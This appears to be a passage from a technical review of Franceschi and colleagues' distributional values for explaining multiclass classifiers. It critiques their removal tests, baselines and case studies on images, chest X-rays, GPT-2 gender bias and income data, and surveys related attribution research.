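Franceschi and colleagues say the disagreement results from cancellation between coalitions, but little cancellation can occur in this classifier. With a fixed baseline, a feature adds the same amounts to the three scores whichever other features are present. The class whose score rises most therefore always gains probability, and the class whose score rises least always loses it. Only the class in between can gain in some coalitions and lose in others.

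Gumbel noise can also make the rankings differ, even for a single coalition, where nothing can cancel. For example, a prediction of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) might change to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) when feature A is added and to (0.17, 0.498, 0.332) when feature B is added. The absolute changes add up to 0.60 for A and 0.66 for B, so B ranks higher. But ι is 0.369 for A and 0.33 for B, because Gumbel noise causes extra flips into and out of the middle class only for A. Ranking the features by the smallest possible probability of change, which doesn't depend on the coupling, would show how much of the disagreement comes from cancellation.

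Franceschi and colleagues also object that standard Shapley values make one feature the most important for all three species, although one species can become more likely only if the others become less likely. These facts are consistent, because petal width, for instance, could raise the probability of one species and lower the other two, changing each probability more than any other feature does.

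Petal length and petal width are strongly correlated, so any ranking of them is fragile. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are correlated. The proof relies on the fact that models can fit the data equally well and still rank such features differently. Retraining the Iris classifier several times would show whether the two scores differ from each other more than each varies between training runs.

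### Removing pixels from two images

To test explanations of why a network favours class c₁ over class c₂, Franceschi and colleagues blacked out parts of the image step by step and tracked the probabilities of both classes. If an explanation has found the right pixels, c₁ should quickly become less likely and c₂ more likely. They compared three removal orders, each starting with the highest value:

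- the transition probability from c₂ to c₁
- the Shapley value for c₁
- the Shapley value for c₂ with its sign reversed

One test used an image of an 8 from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A small network, LeNet5, had classified it correctly. The other test used a photograph of a desktop computer from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A larger network, ResNet-50, had labelled it a monitor. This test removed small square patches instead of single pixels. In both tests, removing pixels or patches in the order given by the transition probabilities lowered the probability of c₁ and raised that of c₂. The other two orders generally worked more slowly or changed only one of the probabilities.

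Franceschi and colleagues report curves for only two images, without aggregate scores or error bars. Transition probabilities can produce a better removal order, but these results don't show that they usually do.

The test also omits an obvious alternative, which is to rank features by their Shapley value for c₁ minus their Shapley value for c₂. A user who has both values can compute this difference immediately. Suppose feature A moves 0.3 of the probability to c₁ from a third class, while feature B moves 0.2 to c₁ from c₂. The Shapley value for c₁ ranks A first, but removing A doesn't make c₂ more likely. The transition probability ranks B first, and so does the difference, which is 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B. Each Shapley order in the test used only one class, so it is unsurprising that removing pixels in those orders often changed only one class's probability.

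### How large the sampling noise is

Franceschi and colleagues repeated their 1,000-order estimate five times and found an average standard deviation per pixel of 2.24 × 10⁻⁵ for the MNIST image. For three ImageNet photographs, the average per patch was between 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.29 × 10⁻⁶. They call this noise negligible, but they don't compare it with the size of the attributions.

The noise is indeed small for attributions to a whole class. The efficiency axiom requires the Shapley values for one class to add up to its probability for the full image minus its probability for the black image, which is at most 1. Dividing this among 784 pixels gives an average of at most 0.0013, so the noise on MNIST is about 2% of the average attribution when the total is close to 1. The ImageNet grid has 1,024 patches, so the average is at most 0.001 and the noise is about 0.3% of it. If the probability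 rises by only 0.5, both percentages double.

Individual transitions are harder to judge. The ImageNet experiments use 26 classes, with 650 possible transitions between them. If a patch changed the outcome with probability 0.001 and all transitions were equally likely, each would have a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, about half the reported noise. But a few transitions probably account for most of the changes, and rare transitions have less noise than common ones. The strongest transitions are therefore likely to be reliable, but weak ones need their own error estimates.

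Repeating the estimate measures only the error from sampling orders of arrival, because the baseline, the coupling and the trained network stay the same every time.

### The same black baseline in the explanation and the test

The removal tests replace removed pixels with black, which is also the baseline for the attributions. Every partly blackened image is therefore a coalition in the game that defines the attributions. The tests can show whether a pixel order summarises this game well, but not whether it describes the network's behaviour on natural images, because a photograph with black squares may be unlike anything in the training data.

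On MNIST, black is also the background colour, so a partly erased digit looks fairly natural. But a pixel that is already black always gets an attribution of zero, so the gaps on the left side of a 3 can't help explain why the image is a 3 and not an 8.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested how the choice of baseline, the values that replace removed pixels, affects the ranking of attribution methods. They ranked more than 15 methods by how quickly a ResNet-50's score fell as they replaced the most important pixels, using over 2,000 ImageNet images. The ranking changed considerably across 11 baselines, including black, average values, noise and shuffled pixels.

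The same problem arises in a linear model. Setting feature i to zero changes the score by w_i x_i, the feature's weight times its value. Picard and colleagues prove that gradient times input and integrated gradients then give the best possible removal order. If the test instead adds random noise to the feature, the average change depends only on the weight w_i, and the plain gradient is optimal. A black baseline therefore favours methods that also compare the input with zero, as the distributional values in these experiments do.

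Changing the baseline doesn't fully solve the problem. Picard and colleagues found that the existing baselines that removed the most information also moved images furthest from the training data. They also tested insertion, which starts with the baseline image and adds the most important pixels first. This gave more stable rankings, but 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data. They propose a baseline image optimised to make the activations in the network's second-to-last layer zero. It removes information with less distortion, but each network needs its own baseline.

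They also found that, for most baselines, the network confidently predicts some class for an image containing only the baseline. This can distort contrastive explanations. Suppose a digit classifier gives a black image a 60% chance of being a 5, and gives the complete image of an 8 no chance of being a 5. By efficiency, the probability of flipping out of class 5 minus the probability of flipping into it must add up to 0.6 over all the pixels. Many pixels may then appear to explain why the image is an 8 rather than a 5 only because the network associates black with a 5.

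Another limitation of insertion and deletion scores, according to *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), is that they measure the output without checking whether the altered image produces it through the same internal computation as the original. The paper also reports that entirely black inputs can produce high confidence.

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) describes averaging over replacement values as more accurate than inserting a constant, but says it requires a lot of computation for inputs with many features. Li and Ting's definition of feature attribution requires support from the data distribution, and they argue that many existing methods fail this requirement. A fixed black baseline doesn't use the data distribution.

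### General objections to Shapley importance

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that both common ways of handling absent features cause problems. With the conditional payoff, adding a redundant copy of a feature can change the attributions even though the predictions stay the same. Suppose feature B contributes 0.6 when it arrives before feature A and nothing when it arrives after, so its Shapley value is 0.3. If a copy of B is added, B and the copy receive 0.2 each, and their combined share rises to 0.4.

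An attacker can exploit the interventional payoff because it uses feature combinations that never occur in real data. In one attack that Kumar and colleagues cite, a model discriminates on real inputs but behaves differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP uses, so the explanation looks fair. Franceschi and colleagues use an interventional payoff in their experiments, so their distributional values share this weakness. They acknowledge that absent features are difficult to handle, but treat this as a separate problem from the one their method addresses.

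The Shapley value can also hide differences between features that interact. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies d independent features, each with an average of zero. The payoff stays at zero until the last feature is added, so every feature receives f(x)/d, regardless of its own value. Distributional values also treat features equally in such cases. If a class has probability 0.8 when all four features are present and 0 otherwise, each feature changes the outcome with probability 0.2.

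Franceschi and colleagues designed their method partly in response to this critique. Another of its objections is that standard Shapley values compare a prediction with an average that may not match any real case. Transition probabilities instead compare two chosen classes, but they still average over coalitions. Kumar and colleagues question whether an average is a sensible summary of every possible comparison.

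Other critics compare Shapley values with logical rules. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) considers a feature relevant if it appears in at least one rule that guarantees the prediction without unnecessary conditions. It shows that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a non-zero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of yes-or-no inputs. The probability of change ι can reveal a relevant feature whose contributions cancel, but it can't correct an irrelevant feature's non-zero value, because in a binary prediction ι is never smaller than the absolute Shapley value.

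### What an attribution cannot reveal

A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would improve their chances. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attributions from any method satisfying completeness and linearity, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can't reliably answer such questions. Using a feature's attribution to infer whether the output rises or falls with that feature near the current input isn't guaranteed to be more accurate than random guessing.

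An example from Kumar and colleagues shows why. Let f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a standard normal distribution. The average prediction is 0 and the prediction at x = 1 is 2, so the only feature receives +2. This positive attribution suggests that increasing x would raise the prediction, but f is already at its maximum. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the difference from the baseline, which does not determine the slope at the input. With more features, a neural network is flexible enough that a feature's attribution can take any value while the network's behaviour near the input stays the same.

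The theorem applies to numerical attributions, but distributional values with a fixed baseline have a similar limitation. They depend only on the model's predictions for the 2ⁿ coalitions, where each feature has either its real value or its baseline value. Two models with the same predictions on these inputs have identical distributional values, even if a 5% higher income helps the applicant in one model and hurts them in the other.

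The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary networks, training ten on each of eight datasets. They used attributions to infer whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method they tested was comparable to guessing. They recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly. For the loan applicant, this means running the model with several slightly different incomes.

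In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue that the theorem results from overly general assumptions and that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They prove that completeness, linearity and a null-feature axiom together force a method to behave much like gradient times input when the model is nearly linear. Their alternative keeps only linearity and builds attributions from simple functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside. In one version with two features, feature 1's attribution is the average prediction over all values of feature 2, with feature 1 fixed at its actual value.

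This approach lets people design attributions for a particular purpose, but it doesn't refute Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, whose assumptions hold for ordinary ReLU networks. An average prediction at one income also doesn't show what would happen at a slightly higher income.

### A more informative test

A better test would include models whose true feature effects are known. For example, a researcher could build a softmax classifier in which one feature lowers the score of class 3 but doesn't affect the scores of classes 1 and 2. Adding this feature might change the prediction from (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) to (0.72, 0.18, 0.10). The odds of class 1 against class 2 remain 4 to 1, so if we judge by the odds, the feature gives no reason to prefer class 1 to class 2.

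With Gumbel noise, the transition probability from class 2 to class 1 is zero, which matches this answer. The gradient of θ₁ − θ₂ is also zero. But the difference between the two changes in probability is 0.24, and inverse-CDF sampling in the order 1, 2, 3 gives a transition probability of 0.10. Testing the methods on a set of such models, including some with interactions, would show which methods credit the wrong features.

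For real images, the test should cover several hundred inputs, including many that the network misclassifies. On each one, c₁ would be the predicted class and c₂ either the correct class or the closest rival. The researcher could measure how quickly the odds of c₁ against c₂ fall during removal and report the average with a confidence interval. The main results should come from runs that use one baseline for the attributions and a different one for the removals. The rivals should include:

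- a random removal order
- the difference between the Shapley values for c₁ and c₂
- the net transition probability, which subtracts flips from c₁ to c₂
- the integrated gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores

Such a study is practical if the features are blocks of pixels. Dividing an MNIST image into 49 blocks of 4 × 4 pixels reduces the number of model runs for 1,000 orders from 784,000 to 49,000. For 500 images, the total is 24.5 million runs. The same runs provide the Shapley values and the transition tables for every coupling, so only a new baseline requires running the model again.

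The study should also include the kind of direct search that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. At each step, the program would try removing each remaining block in turn and keep the removal that most increases the odds of c₂ against c₁. This takes 49 + 48 + … + 1 = 1,225 runs per image. If the search changes the prediction with fewer removals than the attributions do, a user who only wants to know which parts of the image to remove should use the search instead.

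## Case studies on images, X-rays, text and income data

The published case studies are less demanding than a test with known feature effects. In each one, Franceschi and colleagues pick an example, compute its distributional values and interpret the result. The experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and the neural networks in their main paper are older: LeNet5 is from 1998, ResNet-50 from 2015 and GPT-2 from 2019. The main paper covers four kinds of case:

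| Case | Model | Players | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 8 | LeNet5 | Single pixels | Black pixels |
| Three photographs | ResNet-50 | Square patches | Black patches |
| "She" and "he" prompts | GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL | Gender of the subject | The same prompt about a man |
| Income prediction | Random forest | A person's attributes | Another person's attributes |

An earlier workshop paper applies the multiclass version to chest X-rays.

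### A handwritten 8

LeNet5 classified the 8 correctly. A standard Shapley explanation of that prediction is a single map that colours each pixel by whether it raises or lowers the probability of an 8. Franceschi and colleagues instead produce a map for each of the 18 transitions into and out of 8. One map highlights the pixels that distinguish the 8 from a 2. Another highlights pixels that move some probability from 8 to 5. The standard map could show those pixels only as evidence against an 8, without showing that the probability moves to 5.

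Suppose we reveal an image's pixels one at a time in random order, keeping the noise fixed. The sampled label may change several times before the image is complete. Adding up the transition map for flips from 3 to 8 over all pixels gives the average number of times the label changes from 3 to 8. A map can therefore be bright because the label switches back and forth while the image is still half black. Comparing it with the map for flips from 8 to 3 shows whether this happens.

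This example shows that the method can separate evidence about different rivals. The removal tests on the same image examined the harder question of whether the highlighted pixels are the right ones.

### Three photographs

For ResNet-50, Franceschi and colleagues kept the 25 most probable classes and merged the rest into "other". The main text describes a 32 × 32 grid, while the appendix describes patches of 4 × 4 pixels. These agree only if the image measures 128 × 128 pixels, but ResNet-50 usually takes images of 224 × 224. At that size, 4 × 4 patches would give 3,136 players instead of 1,024, so anyone repeating the experiment would first need to establish the image and patch sizes.

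The network labelled the first photograph "Egyptian cat". Different parts of the animal produced flips to that label from different rivals:

- the ears and tail for flips from "fox squirrel"
- a paw for flips from "plastic bag"
- parts of the face for flips from a terrier

The separate maps are more informative than a standard Shapley map for "Egyptian cat", which combines all this evidence. A flip from "plastic bag" requires only that the network gives this label some probability when other parts of the image are black, so the network may still give it almost no probability for the complete photograph.

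Franceschi and colleagues also draw an overview that shows the most likely transition for each patch, leaving out weak ones. The overview is easier to read than 50 maps of flips into and out of one class, but it hides transitions that are nearly as likely. For example, if a patch has a probability of 0.0011 for one transition and 0.0010 for another, the overview shows only the first.

The network misclassified the other two photographs. It labelled the desktop computer from the removal tests a monitor, and the explanation highlighted the base of the screen. This mistake is understandable, because photographs of desktop computers often contain monitors. The network also labelled a confectionery a shoe shop, and the explanation highlighted a region with bottles in the background. Franceschi and colleagues suggest that the network mistook the bottles for shoes.

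The map shows only where the evidence is. The network might instead have responded to rows of objects on shelves, which are common in both kinds of shop. If it still predicted "shoe shop" with a row of boxes in place of the bottles, the shape of the bottles would probably not be the cause.

### Chest X-rays

*Explaining Multiclass Classifiers with Categorical Values*, where the method first appeared, presents three example scenarios in which a classifier detects pneumonia or identifies its type from an X-ray. Contrasts between classes matter because doctors treat bacterial pneumonia with antibiotics and viral pneumonia with supportive care. A classifier that distinguishes healthy, bacterial and viral cases has six possible flips from one class to another. A region that flips the outcome from healthy to bacterial is evidence of disease, while one that flips it from viral to bacterial is relevant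 to the choice of treatment. A Shapley value for "bacterial" adds these two effects into a single number.

Three scenarios illustrate this use, but they can't establish how often the highlighted regions match signs a radiologist would recognise, or whether seeing the regions improves diagnoses.

The baseline needs particular care in medicine. *Challenges and Opportunities of Shapley values in a Clinical Context* (Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) shows that the meaning of a Shapley value depends strongly on the reference distribution used to model feature removal. Black is not a neutral baseline for a chest X-ray, because air looks dark and the fluid in an infected lung looks pale. Blackening a pale patch can make it look like air, which may shift the classifier's prediction towards a healthier lung. Distributional values have the same problem because they use the same altered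 images.

A later paper on the same medical problem, *XAI-Guided Analysis of Residual Networks for Interpretable Pneumonia Detection* (2025), trains a ResNet-50 on children's chest X-rays and explains it with a different method, BayesGrad-CAM, a version of Grad-CAM that also estimates the uncertainty of its heatmaps. The network reaches 95.94% accuracy, but that figure is not evidence about the quality of the heatmaps.

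### Gender and occupation in GPT-2

The text experiment measures how a language model's next words change when a prompt is about a woman instead of a man. Franceschi and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rephrase sentences such as "She works as a", producing prompts like "She earns her living by working as a". They then had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts with a male subject. For each prompt, they computed the log-probabilities of about 100 short continuations and applied softmax over only these continuations. They compared the two versions of each prompt using the Gumbel formula and averaged the results over the pairs.

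In the formal game, gender is one player and each prompt is another. Gender only joins coalitions that contain exactly one prompt, so its distributional value is an average over paired prompts. The experiment does not attribute anything to the individual words "works" or "living".

The male prompt serves as the baseline, so each arrow below runs from the continuation for "he" to the continuation for "she":

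| Prompt | Model | ι | Entropy | Three most likely transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "works as a" | GPT-2 | 0.801 | 2.902 | Pilot → Nurse 0.2948; Pilot → Volunteer 0.1223; Manager → Designer 0.1194 |
| "works as a" | GPT-2 XL | 0.458 | 2.792 | Lawyer → Nurse 0.0716; Designer → Volunteer 0.0713; Pilot → Doctor 0.0645 |
| "wanted to go to the" | GPT-2 | 0.280 | 1.715 | Game → School 0.0998; Game → Party 0.0416; Bar → Party 0.0288 |
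| "wanted to go to the" | GPT-2 XL | 0.126 | 0.793 | Bar → House 0.0607; Party → School 0.0443; House → School 0.0065 |

With shared noise, GPT-2 produces "pilot" for the man and "nurse" for the woman in 29.5% of draws. This transition accounts for 37% of the changes in the first row. If the female prompt were the baseline, every arrow would reverse but keep its probability.

The entropy combines how often the outcome changes with how varied the changes are. Subtracting the entropy of whether the outcome changes, then dividing by ι, leaves the entropy of the transitions among the draws that do change. The reported entropies must be in bits, because natural logarithms couldn't give a value as high as 0.793 in the last row. For "works as a", the calculation gives 2.7 bits in GPT-2 and 3.9 bits in GPT-2 XL, equivalent to about 7 and 15 equally likely transitions. GPT-2 XL changes its answer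 less often, but its changes are spread over more pairs of occupations.

Gender has a smaller effect in the larger model for both prompts, and this ranking isn't due to the Gumbel noise. As shown earlier, the Gumbel probability of change is at most 2m/(1 + m), where m is the smallest possible probability of change. The bound also holds for averages over prompts, so the average m is at least ι/(2 − ι), and it can't exceed ι. For "works as a", the average m is between 0.668 and 0.801 in GPT-2 and between 0.297 and 0.458 in GPT-2 XL. For the other prompt, the ranges are 0.163 to 0.280 and 0.067 to 0.126. The two models' ranges don't overlap for either prompt. But the probability of Pilot → Nurse depends on the coupling.

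The selection of continuations is a bigger concern. Franceschi and colleagues combined hand-picked words, suggestions from ChatGPT and GPT-2's most probable continuations. They then removed common words such as articles and prepositions, which would otherwise dominate the distribution. If the remaining list had 10% of the full probability after either prompt, and gender did not affect the probabilities outside it, ι over all possible continuations would be below 0.15, compared with 0.801 on the list. Choosing probable words for GPT-2 but not for GPT-2 XL could also affect the comparison between the models.

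In the prompt "At the [blank] with her friends is where she wanted to be", the words that reveal the person's gender come after the blank. GPT-2 predicts each word only from the words before it, so gender can't affect its prediction for the blank. Gender could matter only if the researchers scored the whole completed sentence, but the formula in the appendix places the continuation at the end of the prompt. If they used only the words before the blank, this pair contributes zero and lowers the average for "wanted to go to the".

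These tests indicate that, on the prompts and continuations used, both models associate some occupations and places with gender, the smaller one more strongly. The results can't establish how bias changes with model size in general, because there are only two groups of prompts and no confidence intervals.

### Attributing a language model's output to its prompt

A distributional explanation of ordinary text generation would make each word of the prompt a player and measure how often it changes the next token. Research on prompt attribution in 2025 and 2026 mostly starts from a response the model has already produced. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) looks for the words, sentences or paragraphs that influenced the model to generate a particular sequence. *Noiser* (2025) gives each earlier token an importance score for one predicted token. It calls these scores an "importance distribution",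 but the distribution is over input tokens, not possible outputs.

For a whole response y to a prompt x, the usual quantity is its log-probability,

F(x; y) = Σ_t ln p(y_t | x, y_{<t}),

where y_{<t} stands for the tokens before position t. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses this number as its attribution target. *DeltaTrace* (2026) applies the same formula to a selected part of the response, masks the prompt tokens under study, and divides the resulting change in F among them. If masking lowers the probability of a one-token answer from 0.4 to 0.1, the total to divide is ln 4, or about 1.39. The attribution doesn't show which answers take the lost probability.

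*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also keeps the response fixed. It scores a prompt token by how the response's probability changes when the model lacks that token's information. This is hard to compute because a language model predicts each token from all the preceding ones and doesn't directly provide probabilities with one of them missing.

Attribution is also harder for long responses, because the prompt affects later tokens partly through the text generated before them. A word in a maths question may influence an intermediate step, which then influences the answer. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) handles this with a graph that links each generated token to the prompt and to all previously generated tokens. The method passes influence along these links and adds it up for any part of the response the user selects.

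Diffusion language models start with masked positions and fill them in over several steps, rather than generating text from left to right. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) computes a score at each step for how strongly the model favours its own current completion, then attributes that score to the prompt. The explanation changes over time, but at each step it again concerns a single number.

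These seven papers address why a model gave a particular response, and a scalar score suits that question well. None of them provides the transition probabilities needed to show what the model would have written otherwise. Computing these probabilities is feasible for a single next token, since a 20-word prompt with 100 random orders takes about 2,000 model runs. The probability of change doesn't require the full tables. Choosing a baseline is harder, because deleting half the words of a prompt usually leaves text that nobody would write. Whole responses have far too many possible outcomes for a table, but a program could still count how often removing a word changes the sampled response.

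### Race in an income classifier

The Adult dataset contains US census records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Franceschi and colleagues trained a random forest and treated its output as the probability of a high income. They explained the forest's prediction for one misclassified person, whose predicted probability was 0.13. The baseline was a correctly classified person, whose predicted probability was 0.81. The Shapley values therefore add up to −0.68, and only attributes on which the two people differ can contribute.

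The Shapley value of race was close to zero, but its variance was not. Race therefore raises the outcome in some combinations of the two people's attributes and lowers it in others. The size of the variance indicates how often race changes the outcome. If race raised the probability by 0.02 in half of the combinations and lowered it by 0.02 in the rest, the variance would be 0.02, and the outcome would change in only one draw out of 50.

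To support their interpretation, Franceschi and colleagues compare true positive rates, the proportions of high earners that the forest identifies correctly. They then change only the recorded race:

| Group in the test data | Original rate | After changing race |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 46.1% | 53.8% |
| White | 60.7% | 57.3% |

Switching the recorded race of Black high earners to White raises the rate for that group by 7.7 percentage points, and the reverse switch lowers the rate for White high earners by 3.4 points. The original gap is 14.6 points, so the direct effect of the race attribute accounts for about half or about a quarter of it, depending on which group we change. The rest comes from other attributes.

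These rates are good evidence that the forest uses race, which a user who relied on the near-zero Shapley value might have missed. They don't confirm the explanation of the one prediction, because a forest can use race for some people and not for others.

The rates also differ from the distributional value in what they measure. They count people whose predicted probability crosses a cut-off, not changes in a sampled outcome, and they cover only complete records with one attribute altered, while the distributional value also covers mixtures of two people's records. The explanation's most distinctive claim is that race pushes predictions in both directions. A group rate can't test this because it gives only the net change. The rise of 7.7 points could mean that 7.7% of people gained a correct prediction, or that 12% gained one and 4.3% lost one.

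An analyst can easily check the effect of race directly by computing its distributional value exactly. Adult has 14 attributes, so race can join at most 2¹³ = 8,192 coalitions. Each requires two predictions, for a total of at most 16,384 runs of the random forest. Listing separately the coalitions in which race raises and lowers the probability could also reveal which other attribute reverses its effect. Repeating this for every misclassified high earner would show whether the chosen person is typical.

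### Whether people can use these explanations

None of the case studies in the main paper measures how people interpret distributional values or involves a deployed system. Franceschi and colleagues cite research on human explanation to support their approach. In a 2019 review of the social science of explanation, Miller argued that people often want to know why one outcome happened instead of another. This is a reason to offer contrastive explanations, but it doesn't establish that people read a transition map correctly.

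Franceschi and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment with human participants by Fel and colleagues, which found that a major weakness of existing explanation methods is that they don't help people work out what a model is relying on. Franceschi and colleagues suggest that the finer detail of their values may help. The shoe-shop photograph gives a reason to doubt this, because the map shows where the evidence is, but the viewer still has to guess whether shapes, shelves or something else matters.

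More detail could make the explanations harder to use, because a viewer who sees 18 maps can pick the one that best fits what they already believe. In their impact statement, Franceschi and colleagues warn that explanations can lead people to trust a model too much or too little, and that a more complex technique may carry higher risks. They recommend the method for knowledgeable users, not the general public, and plan to develop guidance on presenting the results.

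Even specialists in radiology need help interpreting and evaluating explanations of a model's predictions. Durak, Aktas and colleagues (2026) discuss how to do both in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, and note that most AI models in the field give no basis for their predictions. It would be useful to show radiologists either a standard heatmap or a pair of transition maps, then ask them to predict how the classifier will respond to an altered X-ray. If radiologists don't predict better with the transition maps, the extra detail isn't helping them understand the classifier.

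A limited search found no later applications or independent replications. The public code for the main paper includes a worked example only for the XOR game, so anyone using it to repeat the image, text or income results has to rebuild those experiments from the paper's descriptions. Franceschi and colleagues invite readers to request the code for the other case studies by opening an issue. The copy of the repository's page on Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, lists no issues or forks, but people can reuse a method without leaving a trace there.
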